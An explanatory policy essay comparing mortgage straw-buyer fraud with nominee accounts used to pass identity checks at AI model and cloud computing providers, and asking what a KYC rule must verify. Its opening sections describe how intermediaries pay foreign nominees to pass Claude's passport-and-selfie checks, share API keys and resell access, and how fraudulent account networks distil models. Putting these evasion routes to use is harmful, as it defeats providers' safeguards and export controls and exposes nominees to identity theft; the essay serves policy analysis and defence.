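# Straw Buyers, Nominee Accounts and Know-Your-Customer Rules for Cloud Computing and AI Models

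## What an identity check establishes, and what a nominee hides

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is how a business establishes who its customer is and what risk the customer brings. Banks have run these checks for decades. Some companies that sell access to AI models now run them too, and some proposals would require them of companies that rent out computing power. A nominee is a person or company whose name is on an account, loan or share register in place of someone who stays undisclosed. In mortgage lending, a straw buyer is a nominee who takes out a home loan for another person. Nominees are a problem for any business that relies on KYC because the business can confirm that the nominee exists and the documents are genuine, yet still not know whom it is dealing with.

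A small trade in Russia appears to supply nominees for identity checks on Claude, an AI model that its US maker, Anthropic, does not offer there. Russian users began to face mass identity checks in October 2026. Intermediaries charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get an account through the check, according to Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026). They recruit citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, where Claude is officially available, on building sites and in other workplaces. Each recruit completes the check with their own documents for a small payment. CNews' *В России расцвел хитрый бизнес по преодолению запрета россиянам пользоваться ИИ Claude* (2026) puts the price at 5,000 to 10,000 roubles. Both outlets credit the Telegram channel Baza, so the second report does not confirm the first. The number of customers is unknown.

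The check is fairly strict. According to Antipov (2026), in *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается*, Anthropic uses a verification company, Persona, which requires an original, valid government photo document and in some cases a live selfie. Copies and screenshots are rejected. An Uzbek builder who holds his own passport up to the camera meets all these requirements honestly, and the customer in Russia then continues using the account. A foreign passport is worth paying for because some users complained of losing their accounts after they verified with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026).

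The customer may still lose the account. Antipov points out that Anthropic's regional policy applies to anyone physically in an unsupported country, whatever passport they hold, and that its terms forbid giving a login to someone else. But those are separate controls that depend on other evidence. The identity check establishes only that a particular Uzbek citizen was in front of a camera with a valid passport, not who will use the account the next day.

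Straw buyers have long used the same method to get past mortgage lenders. Can it also defeat identity checks on cloud computing and AI models, and if so, what would a rule have to make providers check besides the customer's name?

### What the accounts give access to

Renting cloud computing means using machines in a provider's data centre over the internet. Providers include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The customer sends programs and data, and the provider's machines run the programs and send back the results. The important machines for AI hold specialised chips. Training a large model may take thousands of these chips for weeks, which is why many developers rent.

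Providers commonly bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). A customer who rents 1,000 chips for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, that comes to about 2.6 × 10^24 operations at full speed, though real training runs fall well short of full speed. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) emphasizes that providers already know how much computing each customer uses, because they bill for it, and can cut a customer off at any moment. A seller that has shipped a chip abroad can't measure how much the buyer uses it or cut off access.

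With a model provider's account, by contrast, the provider runs the AI model and the customer sends it requests. People do this through a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send requests and receive answers automatically. For API access, the provider issues a secret key, a long string of characters, and charges the account for each request made with it. Anyone who holds the key can use the model, so several people can share one account. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes sellers who split a single $200 monthly plan among several users.

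A cloud provider usually knows how much computing a customer uses but little about what it is for. A model provider can read the requests and answers, so it knows much more about what the account is doing. Neither provider learns who is using the account just by providing the service.

Governments and companies want to know that for three reasons.

- Export controls: the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a buyer who cannot lawfully get the chips might rent them at a distance, with no need to smuggle servers as in the case behind AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).
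- Copying of models: a competitor can train its own model on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a single network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts for this purpose.
- Dangerous misuse: someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon has good reason to keep their own name off the account, and can return under another name after a ban.

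Most hidden users may not belong to any of these groups. Qian, who studies the Chinese market in resold access, argues that Anthropic and the White House, which issued a similar warning in April 2026, both misread that market. She says the customers include professors, students, hobbyists and ordinary software developers, many of whom want a model that is cheap or that they cannot otherwise get. Her evidence comes partly from informal conversations and does not provide a count. If she is even roughly right, a provider that finds a nominee learns very little about what the actual user wanted. But she also says that a terrorist could plausibly get access by the same route as a hobbyist.

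### How KYC came from banking into AI policy

KYC rules for banks grew out of laws against money laundering. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 led to rules requiring them to verify the identity of people who open accounts. In January 2021, an executive order directed the US Commerce Department to draft identity rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies, mainly to counter hacking. By 2023 Brad Smith of Microsoft was calling for methods borrowed from KYC in AI development, and in October of that year Egan and Heim proposed a full scheme for providers of AI computing. They noted that US cloud providers then had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips.

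Model companies introduced identity checks on their own initiative. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a government document and a live selfie. According to Qian, Claude was the first major consumer AI service to go that far. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that the company was preparing new checks, and the wave of checks that hit Russian users followed in October. In November the US government became involved again, with a rule on remote access to chips.

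### The parts of a check

What the AI companies have borrowed so far is mostly the front end of a longer procedure. A bank's version has five parts:

1. The bank identifies the customer. It collects a name, a date of birth, an address and usually an official number.
2. It verifies those details against something other than the customer's word, such as a passport, a credit file or a live photograph.
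3. If the customer is a company, the bank asks which human beings ultimately own or control it. These people are the beneficial owners.
4. It asks what the account is for and what activity to expect, and uses the answers to build a risk profile.
5. It monitors the account afterwards, compares the activity with the profile, and reports what looks suspicious to the authorities.

BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, outlines much the same procedure for AI companies. Staff would check an ID or a photograph, ask what the customer intends to do, request evidence of responsible use, draw up a risk profile, monitor inputs and outputs, and send suspicious activity reports to law enforcement.

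Suppose an organiser, the person who arranges for a nominee and benefits from the account, pays a student to open a cloud account. The student gives her real name and shows her real passport, so she completes the first two parts of the check truthfully. The third part doesn't apply because she is not a company. When the provider asks what the account is for, she repeats what the organiser told her, that it is for a small image-recognition project for a university course. This is the first false statement in the procedure, and the provider has no easy way to test it.

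The remaining part, monitoring, is the most likely to expose a nominee, though it starts only after the provider has accepted the nominee as a customer. If the account starts running hundreds of chips day and night, the provider has grounds to ask questions. BlueDot gives a similar example of a developer who uses far more computing than the stated project requires. But the provider is comparing the activity with a profile that the organiser in effect wrote. An organiser who picks a more ambitious cover story can use more computing without looking unusual, and one who recruits ten students can keep each account's use modest.

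### Four roles that a check tends to treat as one

The student's case works because "the customer" can mean several people. The roles that matter are the name on the account, the payer, the actual user (the person or organisation that directs what the account does and receives the results), and the party that bears the loss if something goes wrong. Most forms are written as if the first three were the same person, which is true when somebody takes out a subscription for personal use. In that case, a business that has checked the name has also checked the payer and the user.

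| Arrangement | Name on the account | Payer | Actual user | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal subscription | Subscriber | Subscriber | Subscriber | Subscriber, for charges or a ban |
| Company cloud account | Company | Finance department | Engineers | Company |
| Paid verification in Russia | Migrant worker, on the identity record | Customer in Russia | Customer in Russia | Customer, if the account closes; worker, if someone misuses the identity |
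| Resold access through a pool of accounts | Recruited or invented person | Reseller, sometimes with a stolen card | Reseller's customers | Provider, cardholder or recruit |

AI accounts differ most from loans in the last column. A deceived mortgage lender stands to lose its own money. A deceived provider is often paid on time, and the harm, whether a cyberattack or a weakened export control, falls on people who had no part in the account. But Qian lists resellers who register accounts in bulk to collect free credit, and others who buy access with stolen cards, and in those cases the provider can lose money too. On the whole, though, a provider has less financial reason than a lender to find out who the actual user is.

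The payer's identity can be a useful clue, since a bank has usually checked whoever holds the card, but it is a poor substitute for knowing who the user is. Parents pay for their children, and an organiser can give a nominee the money to pay with.

### Nominees, stolen identities, invented people and lawful agents

A business that finds a mismatch between the name and the user still has to work out what kind it is. A stolen identity belongs to a real person who has not agreed to its use and may learn of the account only from a bill or the police. A live selfie is a reasonable defence because the thief has that person's document but not their face. With an invented identity, no such person exists. Someone has made up the details, or mixed real and false ones, and produced documents to match. The defence is to examine the documents closely or ask the authority that supposedly issued them.

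Neither defence stops a nominee, because the face matches, the passport is real, and the nominee will repeat the selfie if asked. Sellers of accounts seem to have noticed. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, describes Chinese-language forums where members discuss AI-generated documents and complain about their quality. He also describes a more laborious method from a viral post on the Chinese social network RedNote, in which a user told of riding 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle, from Bali to Sumatra, to offer villagers cash for passing the check in person. Nobody has independently confirmed that any of those deals went through, but the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found Claude accounts for sale in the names of Indonesians, at 350 to 2,400 yuan depending on the plan, with no guarantee against a later ban.

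Statistics on blocked fraud do not measure how common nominees are. Persona analysed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected as fraudulent across many industries in the first half of 2026. Antipov cites the company's finding that 86.2% of the cases involved presenting fake images or other imitations to the camera. A willing nominee shows the camera a real face, so one who passes the check would not be counted among the rejected selfies.

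A nominee can also become a victim. A villager who agrees to verify one account for cash is a nominee for that account. If the buyer keeps the images and resells them, and someone else uses them to open a bank account, the villager is now a victim of identity theft. Qian warns of this, and adds that the person in the images would bear the legal and reputational consequences. She cites Worldcoin as a precedent. The project registers people by scanning their irises, and scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. Some nominees are victims from the start, because the organiser has misled them about what they are signing up for.

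Lawful agents raise the opposite difficulty, because the named holder and the user are different, as with a nominee, but nothing is wrong. A trustee holds property in his or her own name for the benefit of others. A university's purchasing department opens a cloud account that forty researchers will use and none of them will pay for. The trustee owes duties that a court will enforce, and the university can say which researcher ran which job and will take responsibility if one of them breaks the rules. An organiser usually uses a nominee so that nobody can ask who is really using the account.

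A provider cannot treat every mismatch as fraud without turning away a large part of its business customers. A card in one name and an account in another is a red flag, which calls for a closer look but does not prove fraud on its own. The provider then has to find out whom the account holder is acting for, and whether the holder will say so when asked. A man in Tashkent who passes the check so that his cousin in Moscow can use Claude for her homework is a nominee by any definition, even though no organiser has paid him.

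## How a straw-buyer scheme works and who is left with the loss

US investigators sort mortgage fraud by motive. In fraud for housing, a borrower lies to get a home, usually by overstating income or hiding debts, but intends to repay the loan. Fraud for profit aims to take money from the lender and often involves several loans and paid participants. Law enforcement and the mortgage industry worry more about fraud for profit, according to the FBI's *2007 Mortgage Fraud Report* (2008).

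A straw purchase can leave a lender with a loss even when nobody involved set out to take its money. *The Detection and Deterrence of Mortgage Fraud Against Financial Institutions* (2009), a paper for bank examiners by the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, describes a couple with too much debt to qualify for a mortgage. The wife's father applied instead and got a loan for 97% of the home's value. The couple moved in but could not make the payments. When the lender's agent called, the father said that he did not live there and that his daughter and son-in-law were supposed to be paying. He refused to pay, although he had signed the contract, and the lender foreclosed at a loss.

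In 2011 the FBI defined mortgage fraud as a material misstatement, misrepresentation or omission that a lender relies on to fund, purchase or insure a loan. Edwards (2019), in *The Concept and Federal Crime of Mortgage Fraud*, criticizes this definition by comparing it with the four federal laws that prosecutors use most often, which cover false statements to lenders, mail fraud, wire fraud and bank fraud. None of these laws requires proof that the lender relied on the lie, but all four require proof of a guilty state of mind, which the FBI's definition leaves out (an earlier version did say "intentional"). Edwards would define the crime as intentionally misrepresenting a fact in connection with a mortgage application, knowing that it is false, where the misrepresentation is either material or meant to influence the lender.

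Edwards also reports an objection from William Black, a scholar of financial crime, who points out that the FBI took the two categories from the Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' own trade body. Black argues that the categories direct attention to borrowers and away from executives who enrich themselves by having their own bank make bad loans. His complaint is fair for the 2008 financial crisis, but the categories are still useful for straw buyers because they depend on whether anyone ever meant to repay.

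### From recruitment to default

In a scheme for profit, the organiser first needs people with good credit. FFIEC describes a ring that acquired 25 run-down houses, some of them uninhabitable, and found buyers through its members' church, clubs and other associations. Each recruit agreed to buy one house unseen in return for a promised $7,500. The ring told recruits that they would not have to live there and that tenants were already in place, so they would have no monthly payments. Only a handful received the promised money.

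According to FFIEC, willing straws often see nothing dishonest in the arrangement because they believe whoever gets the money will repay the loan. FFIEC also uses the term "straw" for people who don't know that someone is using their identity, but these people are victims of identity theft rather than nominees.

Next the organiser makes the house look more valuable than it is. Lenders rely on an appraiser, a professional who estimates what a property would sell for. The ring with the 25 houses got its appraiser to cooperate by promising him all 25 appraisals. A sham sale can also inflate the price. HUD OIG, the US housing department's inspector general, describes a commercial case in which the owners of Troy Technology Park in Michigan bought it for about $42 million, then sold it to a co-conspirator for about $70 million. Relying on the false price, a lender provided $45 million, more than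 the owners had paid for the property.

On the loan application that follows, the straw's name and credit history are real, but the ring usually lies about much of the rest, including the straw's income, job and savings and whether the straw will live in the house. Occupancy matters because lenders charge owner-occupiers less and ask them for smaller deposits. In a Texas scheme covered by National Mortgage Professional's *Five Texans Sentenced in Mortgage Fraud Scheme*, one participant chose the properties and arranged for false employment confirmations and false letters describing money as a gift. Two others recruited the buyers, and a loan officer helped with the applications.

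At closing, a settlement agent collects the loan and the deposit, pays the seller and arranges the transfer of the house. The seller is the organiser or a company the organiser controls, so this payment brings the lender's money into the scheme. The settlement statement is supposed to list every payment. FFIEC warns that fraudulent deals often have two different versions, and that payments to people with no claim on the property may be listed as marketing fees, repairs or renovations. The organiser can easily use such entries to pay accomplices.

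Some organisers then let the loan go unpaid from the first month, as the ring with the 25 houses did. Others keep the house for a while and rent it out, which the FBI's *Financial Institution/Mortgage Fraud* calls equity skimming. After closing, the straw signs the property over to the organiser with a quitclaim deed, which transfers whatever rights the signer has without guaranteeing that the signer has any. The organiser collects rent but makes no mortgage payments, and the lender forecloses several months later.

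### A $200,000 house sold for $300,000

Suppose an organiser's company buys a house for its market value of $200,000. An appraiser in on the scheme values it at $300,000, and the company sells it on paper for that price to a straw buyer with a clean credit record. A bank lends her $270,000. The organiser secretly gives her the other $30,000 as a deposit and gets it back at closing because his company is the seller. Nobody makes any loan payments, so the bank forecloses and sells the house for $170,000.

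| Transaction | Organiser's side | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the house | −$200,000 | |
| Secretly paying the straw's deposit | −$30,000 | |
| Lending to the straw | | −$270,000 |
| Selling the house to the straw | +$300,000 | |
| Foreclosure sale | | +$170,000 |
| **Result** | **+$70,000** | **−$100,000** |

The organiser has to pay the straw, the appraiser and any other accomplices out of the $70,000. The remaining $30,000 of the bank's loss is the difference between what the house was worth and what it fetched in a forced sale, and nobody in the scheme receives it. The table leaves out interest, fees, legal costs and any rent the organiser collected.

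The bank lent 135% of the house's true value, though on paper it lent 90%. The false price caused most of the damage. At the true price, with a 10% deposit, the loan would be $180,000 and the same foreclosure would cost the bank $10,000. The organiser would have paid out $220,000 and received $200,000, so he would be $20,000 out of pocket, though in control of a house.

The straw buyer takes out a loan that the organiser could not get or did not want in his own name. This also lets him repeat the scheme. A recent foreclosure on his own record would make a second mortgage hard to get, but his name is on none of the paperwork, so he only needs to find another straw buyer.

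### Why the bank's reasoning fails

The bank did check its customer. The straw buyer exists, her driving licence is real, and her credit file shows years of bills paid on time. The bank uses that file to estimate how likely she is to default.

Suppose 2% of borrowers with her record end up in foreclosure. If the house were really worth $300,000 and sold for 85% of its value in a forced sale, as the $200,000 house did, the bank would get back $255,000 and lose $15,000. Its expected loss would be 2% of that, or $300, which the interest would easily cover. But the 2% figure is based on borrowers who decide for themselves whether to pay, and who usually live in the house and have their own savings in it. Here the organiser decides, and he never meant to pay, so the bank's real expected loss is close to the full $100,000.

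The bank priced the loan on the straw's credit record, but repayment depended on the organiser. Checking her licence or credit file more closely would not have helped, because both were accurate. The bank could have caught some other lies, such as an invented salary, but a straw who earns a good salary can report it truthfully.

### The straw's legal position

After the foreclosure, the straw buyer still owes the bank the missing $100,000 because she signed for the loan. The organiser's promise to make the payments does not bind the bank. Some US states limit a lender's right to pursue a borrower for such a shortfall, but the foreclosure damages her credit record in every state.

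She may also have committed a crime. Under federal law, anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to influence a covered lender faces up to 30 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. As Edwards shows, courts do not require that the bank believed the statement or lost anything by it. A straw who declares that she will live in the house, knowing that she will not, can therefore be guilty even if she believes, as straws commonly do, that somebody else will repay the loan, and even if the organiser makes every payment.

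A straw whom the organiser truly misled has a better defence, because the false-statement law requires her to know that what she said was false, and mail and wire fraud require an intent to defraud. What the bank asked her can also matter, because a federal appeals court held in 2013 that leaving something out is not a false statement under the false-statement law, though other courts have taken a broader view. A straw who said nothing about the organiser may therefore escape a false-statement charge, but if she signed a form denying that anyone else was involved, prosecutors can try to prove that statement false.

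### Two prosecuted schemes

Osman Al-Bari of Washington, D.C., led a group that paid straw buyers to purchase 25 properties in Maryland, Virginia and the capital. Many of the loan applications misstated the buyers' income and assets, and the group created false invoices for renovations by its own company, according to National Mortgage News' *DC Man Sentenced to Six Plus Years in Straw Buyer Scheme*. Al-Bari received 78 months in prison. The fraudulent loans totaled more than $19 million, or about $760,000 a property. A judge sentenced Al-Bari's associate Terrence White to 42 months and ordered him to pay $4.2 million in restitution, according to National Mortgage News' *Maryland Man Sentenced for $19M Fraud Scheme*, which also reported the loan total. The restitution is far smaller than the loans, presumably in part because the lenders still had houses to sell.

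A more recent group did business as Jeff Funding and ran an office in Spring, Texas. It bought homes through straws and collected millions of dollars in rent and pandemic assistance while the mortgages went unpaid and lenders foreclosed, according to the IRS's *Ringleader sentenced in multimillion-dollar fraud operation which saddled victims with crushing debt* (2025). The conspiracy dated back to 2017 and led to 17 convictions, including those of two mortgage brokers and several straws. Its leader, Steven Morizono, was sentenced to 121 months in prison. One of the brokers, who also recruited people and managed the office, got 94 months, and the bookkeeper, who forged documents, got 84. David Best, who set up shell companies and was himself the straw on numerous properties, got 60.

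Jeff Funding also ran a personal-loan fraud in which it recruited people with poor credit and raised their scores by falsely reporting that they were victims of identity theft. It then took part of each loan they obtained and left them with debts they could not manage. A lender who reviewed one of these files would have identified the borrower correctly but seen a misleading credit history.

A straw buyer can also help someone keep a house. Nathaniel Anderson, a former mayor of Willingboro, New Jersey, arranged a short sale of his house to a business associate. In a short sale, a lender lets a struggling owner sell for less than the mortgage debt and writes off the rest. According to the Justice Department, the documents falsely stated that the two had no earlier business relationship, that she would live in the house, and that he would not stay on. The write-off cost a government-sponsored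 mortgage company more than $200,000. In June 2026 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and her to eight months of home confinement, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Former NJ mayor sentenced to prison for short sale mortgage fraud* (2026).

### Insiders and other victims

The Texas brokers are typical of these schemes. In October 2004 the FBI told Congress that 80% of all reported mortgage fraud losses involved collaboration or collusion by industry insiders, who used their position to override lenders' controls. The figure is often misquoted. Edwards, for example, gives it as 80% of all mortgage fraud, but a few large schemes can account for much of the money lost, so the share of cases may be different. The bureau based the figure on its own investigations and on fraud reports, which may miss schemes that nobody recognised. On its current page, the bureau says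 only that insiders are involved in a "high percentage" of mortgage fraud.

Lenders often sell their mortgages, so the loss may fall on someone other than the lender that approved the straw. FFIEC notes that an institution buying a loan frequently has no part in making it and relies on the seller's checks. In March 2007 the FBI's *New Partnership to Combat Problem* put federally insured financial institutions at about 57% of the victims in its open cases, investors at 35% and government bodies at 8%. Neighbours also lose, because foreclosed houses deteriorate and lower the value of those around them. The Justice Department says that in a Virginia case that ended in prison sentences in 2026, two fraudsters sold some clients' homes without their knowledge, including to straws, and kept the equity.

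The same FBI page from 2007 contains an arithmetical error that greatly overstates the growth in cases. It gives the increase in mortgage fraud investigations, from 436 in September 2002 to 1,036 in early 2007, as 237%. The correct increase is 138%, since the later figure is about 237% of the earlier one. The bureau's report the following year correctly gave the rise from 436 to 1,204 as 176%. By the end of 2011 there were 2,590 pending investigations, 71% of them involving losses above $1 million, according to the FBI's *Mortgage Fraud*.

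None of these figures shows how common straw buyers are, because they cover every type of mortgage fraud and depend on how many investigators the bureau assigns. Edwards cites an estimate that about 120 agents were working on mortgage fraud in 2007, when banks were filing some 50,000 suspicious activity reports a year.

### What loan records show about hidden investors

Loan records offer a way to measure hidden fraud without waiting for an investigation. Elul, Payne and Tilson (2023), in *Owner-Occupancy Fraud and Mortgage Performance*, looked for investors who had claimed that they would live in the house they were buying. The study, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, covers 584,499 US home-purchase loans made between 2005 and 2017. The researchers matched each loan to the borrower's credit file, with names and addresses scrambled. They classed a borrower as a hidden investor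 if three things were true:

- the borrower had declared that the house would be their own home;
- their address was the same one quarter before the loan and four quarters after it;
- a year after the loan, they had more than one first mortgage (the main loan on a property, as opposed to a second loan on top).

By this measure, hidden investors peaked at 6.8% of borrowers in the first half of 2006 and fell to 2 to 3% after the housing bubble. They were about a third of all investors. They paid roughly 0.26 percentage points less interest than comparable investors who told the truth, or about $700 a year on a $270,000 loan.

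Hidden investors also defaulted far more often than declared investors. The study counts a loan as in default if it falls at least 60 days behind within two years. The raw default rate for hidden investors was more than double, and it was still 75% higher after adjustment for credit score, loan size and other known risks. They took out under 4% of the loans but accounted for more than 11% of the dollars in default. The gap in default rates was widest where the house had become worth much less than the debt, and hidden investors who defaulted were less likely than other defaulters to have run up credit card debt first. Elul and colleagues conclude that many of them chose to stop paying when the house was no longer worth keeping.

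The method could mistake some honest people for investors. A family that moves but cannot sell its old home has two mortgages, and a credit bureau may be slow to record a new address. To test for the first problem, the researchers added data on local price changes and how slowly homes were selling. To test for the second, they excluded defaults in the first year. The higher default rate remained in both tests. The researchers also left out people who had not moved and had only one mortgage, about 12% of declared owner-occupiers, because they could not tell which of them were honest.

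These are mostly people who borrowed in their own names and lied about how they would use the house, so the default rates do not measure straw buying. Some straw buyers may be among them, since the method would include one who stayed in her own mortgaged home, but not one who rented. The study shows that a lender can have the right name and a fairly good credit score and still badly misjudge a loan because of one false answer about how the house will be used. Banks that kept the loans, and so bore the losses, seem to have been no better at spotting the lie than those that sold them.

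### Red flags and controls

FFIEC's advice to examiners is mostly about the transaction and the property. FFIEC tells lenders to establish who will own the house, who will live in it and what it will ultimately be used for, and to review the file before and after paying out the loan. The table applies some of FFIEC's checks to the $300,000 sale.

| Check | What it could turn up |
|---|---|
| History of the title | The seller bought the house a few weeks earlier for $200,000 |
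| Independent review of the appraisal | Similar houses nearby sell for about $200,000 |
| Bank statements over several months | The straw's $30,000 arrived shortly before the application |
| Both sides of the settlement statement | A company with no claim on the house received money for "renovations" |
| Search of the deeds after closing | The straw has signed the house over to the organiser |
| Visit or call after closing | A tenant lives there, and the straw is still at her old address |

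An identity check would reveal none of this, because it covers the straw buyer and not the money or the house. Other red flags on FFIEC's list relate more directly to the borrower but still have little to do with whether she is who she says she is. They include an income that doesn't fit the job, a buyer who works too far away to live in the house, someone else signing on the borrower's behalf, and a sale between relatives with no estate agent.

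Each of these red flags can have an innocent explanation. Parents give their children deposits, and a buyer who is abroad may well need someone else to sign. The FFIEC therefore gives more weight to several red flags together than to any one alone.

The controls also depend on who carries them out. In the $300,000 sale, the appraiser is part of the scheme, so a second valuation helps only if the bank chooses the second appraiser itself. The same problem arises when a broker in the scheme confirms the straw's job, or a settlement agent prepares one statement for the bank and another for the seller.

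Checks after closing are harder for the organiser to pass, because somebody has to live in the house or it stands empty. Elul and colleagues suggest that lenders or regulators might audit loans after they are made, because false claims about occupancy are hard to detect earlier. By then the $270,000 is gone, but a ring with 25 houses needs 25 loans, and a bank that finds a tenant in the first house can stop lending on the others.

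## Deciding whose identity the rule needs

A mortgage lender checks identity because it wants its money back, so it most needs to know who will decide whether to make the payments. Someone writing a rule for cloud computing or AI models has to decide the rule's purpose first. The provider needs to identify the payer if the rule is meant to protect the provider's income, the customer's owner if it is meant to keep Chinese companies from using American chips, and the actual user if it is meant to keep criminals away from a powerful model.

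The US Commerce Department published the government's first proposal for a cloud rule in January 2024. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024), Allison and Triolo observed that it was meant to solve three problems at once: foreign hacking, evasion of chip controls, and the wider dangers of advanced AI. The rule would have required providers to collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and to identify the beneficial owners of accounts. Only the IP address gives a clue to the actual user, who can disguise it by routing traffic through another country. Allison and Triolo thought it unclear whether the data would let officials judge the risks.

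### Owner, payer or actual user

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is mainly about owners. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says it wants to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing to or for certain companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership), in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Anthropic had already made a similar choice in September 2025, when it barred from its services any company majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, including its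 operations abroad, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported.

Ownership is a sensible test for a subsidiary, because a parent can order its subsidiary to hand over whatever it has, but it is a poor test for a nominee. Suppose a Malaysian engineer owns a small company outright and rents chips on behalf of a laboratory in Shanghai, which sends the programs and collects the trained model. The share register correctly lists a Malaysian owner, but the laboratory is the actual user. The words "to or for" may be broad enough to cover the laboratory, though anyone applying them would first have to find out that it is involved.

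Some rules depend on who the user is. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Fable, one of Anthropic's models. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic temporarily blocked all customers to ensure compliance. Presumably the company had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. It knew who many of its account holders were, but a Canadian engineer may be using an American company's account.

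*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites airlines, along with banks, as a precedent for giving computing providers public duties, since airlines must verify passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board. Airlines routinely check the passenger at the gate, so it matters little who bought the ticket. But a cloud provider checks somebody only once, not each time the account is used.

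A nominee's name on the account still has some value. Heim and colleagues point out that providers' records link computer use to real people and so help investigators after an incident. If the police can find the nominee, she may be able to tell them who paid her. But this helps only after the harm, and only if she met the organiser or kept a message from him.

Other purposes may not require a name. A model provider that wants to stop a competitor from copying its model can block suspicious requests without learning who sent them. To keep a banned user out, the provider has to recognise him when he returns, which is different from learning his name. If he returns through a nominee, the provider sees the nominee's face and passport, so a list of banned names will not help.

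### Lending, computing and model access compared

| | Mortgage | Rented computing | Access to an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the nominee lends | A good credit record | An eligible nationality, address or company affiliation | The same, or an account with a clean history |
| Who usually loses | The lender, or whoever bought or insured the loan | People outside the deal | People outside the deal, or the model's developer |
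| When the harm shows | Within months, when payments stop | After the job has run, if anyone traces it | Within hours for a cyberattack, or months later for a copied model |
| Whether a missed payment gives warning | Yes | Rarely | Rarely, except with stolen cards |
| Whether the business can withdraw the service | No, the money has gone | Yes, but not the results | Yes, but not the answers already given |

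The nominees also take very different risks. A straw buyer signs for a debt of several hundred thousand dollars, and the ring that bought 25 houses had to promise each recruit $7,500. Someone who verifies an account for another person usually takes on no debt. The risks of letting someone else use your passport and face are real but easy to overlook, so people will do it for little money.

The main difference is still that a lender loses its own money, while a provider usually gets paid. A provider's bad customer has good reason to pay on time, because an unpaid bill would draw attention and end the access. Someone who rents chips to avoid an export control is good business for the provider, because they buy a lot and pay promptly.

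One exception is when the organiser pays with a stolen card, because the cardholder's bank can reclaim the money and leave the provider unpaid for its computing. Another is distillation, which hurts a model's developer by giving a competitor the benefit of its work for the price of the answers. But the developer is not always the company selling the access. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, networks of fraudulent accounts spread their requests across Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms. A cloud platform selling access to another company's model earns money from these requests, while the developer suffers most of the damage.

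### What a check is worth to the business that pays for it

A business that considers only its own money will run a check on an applicant if

**catch rate × probability × loss > cost**

The catch rate is the share of bad customers that the check would stop. The probability is the chance that a given applicant is bad, and the loss is what the business would lose by accepting a bad one.

Suppose a check costs $50 and stops 40% of bad customers, and one applicant in 500 is bad. Each check then has a 0.08% chance of stopping a bad customer, so the business spends $62,500 on 1,250 checks for every one it stops. The checks are worth running only if a bad customer would cost the business more than that.

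| Whose losses count | Loss from one bad customer | Expected saving per check | Saving minus the $50 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's | $100,000 | $80 | +$30 |
| Provider's | $5,000 | $4 | −$46 |
| Provider's, plus $200,000 of harm to others | $205,000 | $164 | +$114 |

Only the lender runs the check, although the provider's bad customer does twice as much damage overall. Better technology would not change the provider's decision, because even a check that stopped every bad customer would save it only $10 per applicant. With the original check, the provider would break even only if one applicant in 40 were bad.

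The provider's position is a little worse than this, because a bad customer also brings in money. If each would have earned the provider $8,000 in profit, stopping one saves $5,000 but loses $8,000. The provider would then be better off without the check even if the check were free.

In *Holding Platforms Liable* (2024), Hua and Spier model a platform that charges businesses to reach its users and can pay to detect and block harmful ones. When harmful businesses have too little money to pay for most of the damage they do, a platform that owes the victims nothing spends nothing on detection, because a harmful business pays the same price as a safe one and blocking it only loses revenue. If the platform is liable, it looks for these businesses only when the damages it expects to pay for each one exceed the price that business pays. A cloud provider sells its own service and does not bring two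 groups together, but it faces the same choice between a customer's payments and other people's losses.

Hua and Spier also find that a platform that has to pay very large damages spends more on detection than is good for society, because it ignores what the blocked businesses would have gained from access. The figure in the table therefore justifies spending up to $164 only on a check that actually stops 40% of the customers who cause this harm.

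That condition is hard to meet for nominees. Checking a passport and a live selfie might stop 40% of all bad customers, because most of them use stolen or invented identities, but hardly any nominees. If the check stops only 1% of nominees, and one applicant in 500 is a nominee for someone dangerous, its expected value is $4.10 per applicant, even counting all the harm to others. Requiring every provider to run it would then waste money. Repeating the check on the named customer will not raise the catch rate, so the rule-writer has to make the provider look for the actual user.

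### Do businesses really check less when others bear the loss?

Mortgage lending offers some evidence, because lenders can sell their loans and pass on the risk. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) studied more than a million US home loans from 2001 to 2006, concentrating on those with little paperwork, where the lender's own enquiries matter most. Investors were wary of borrowers with credit scores below 620, so a lender could sell a loan more easily at 621 than at 619. Investors bought more than twice as many of the low-paperwork loans just above the cutoff as just below it.

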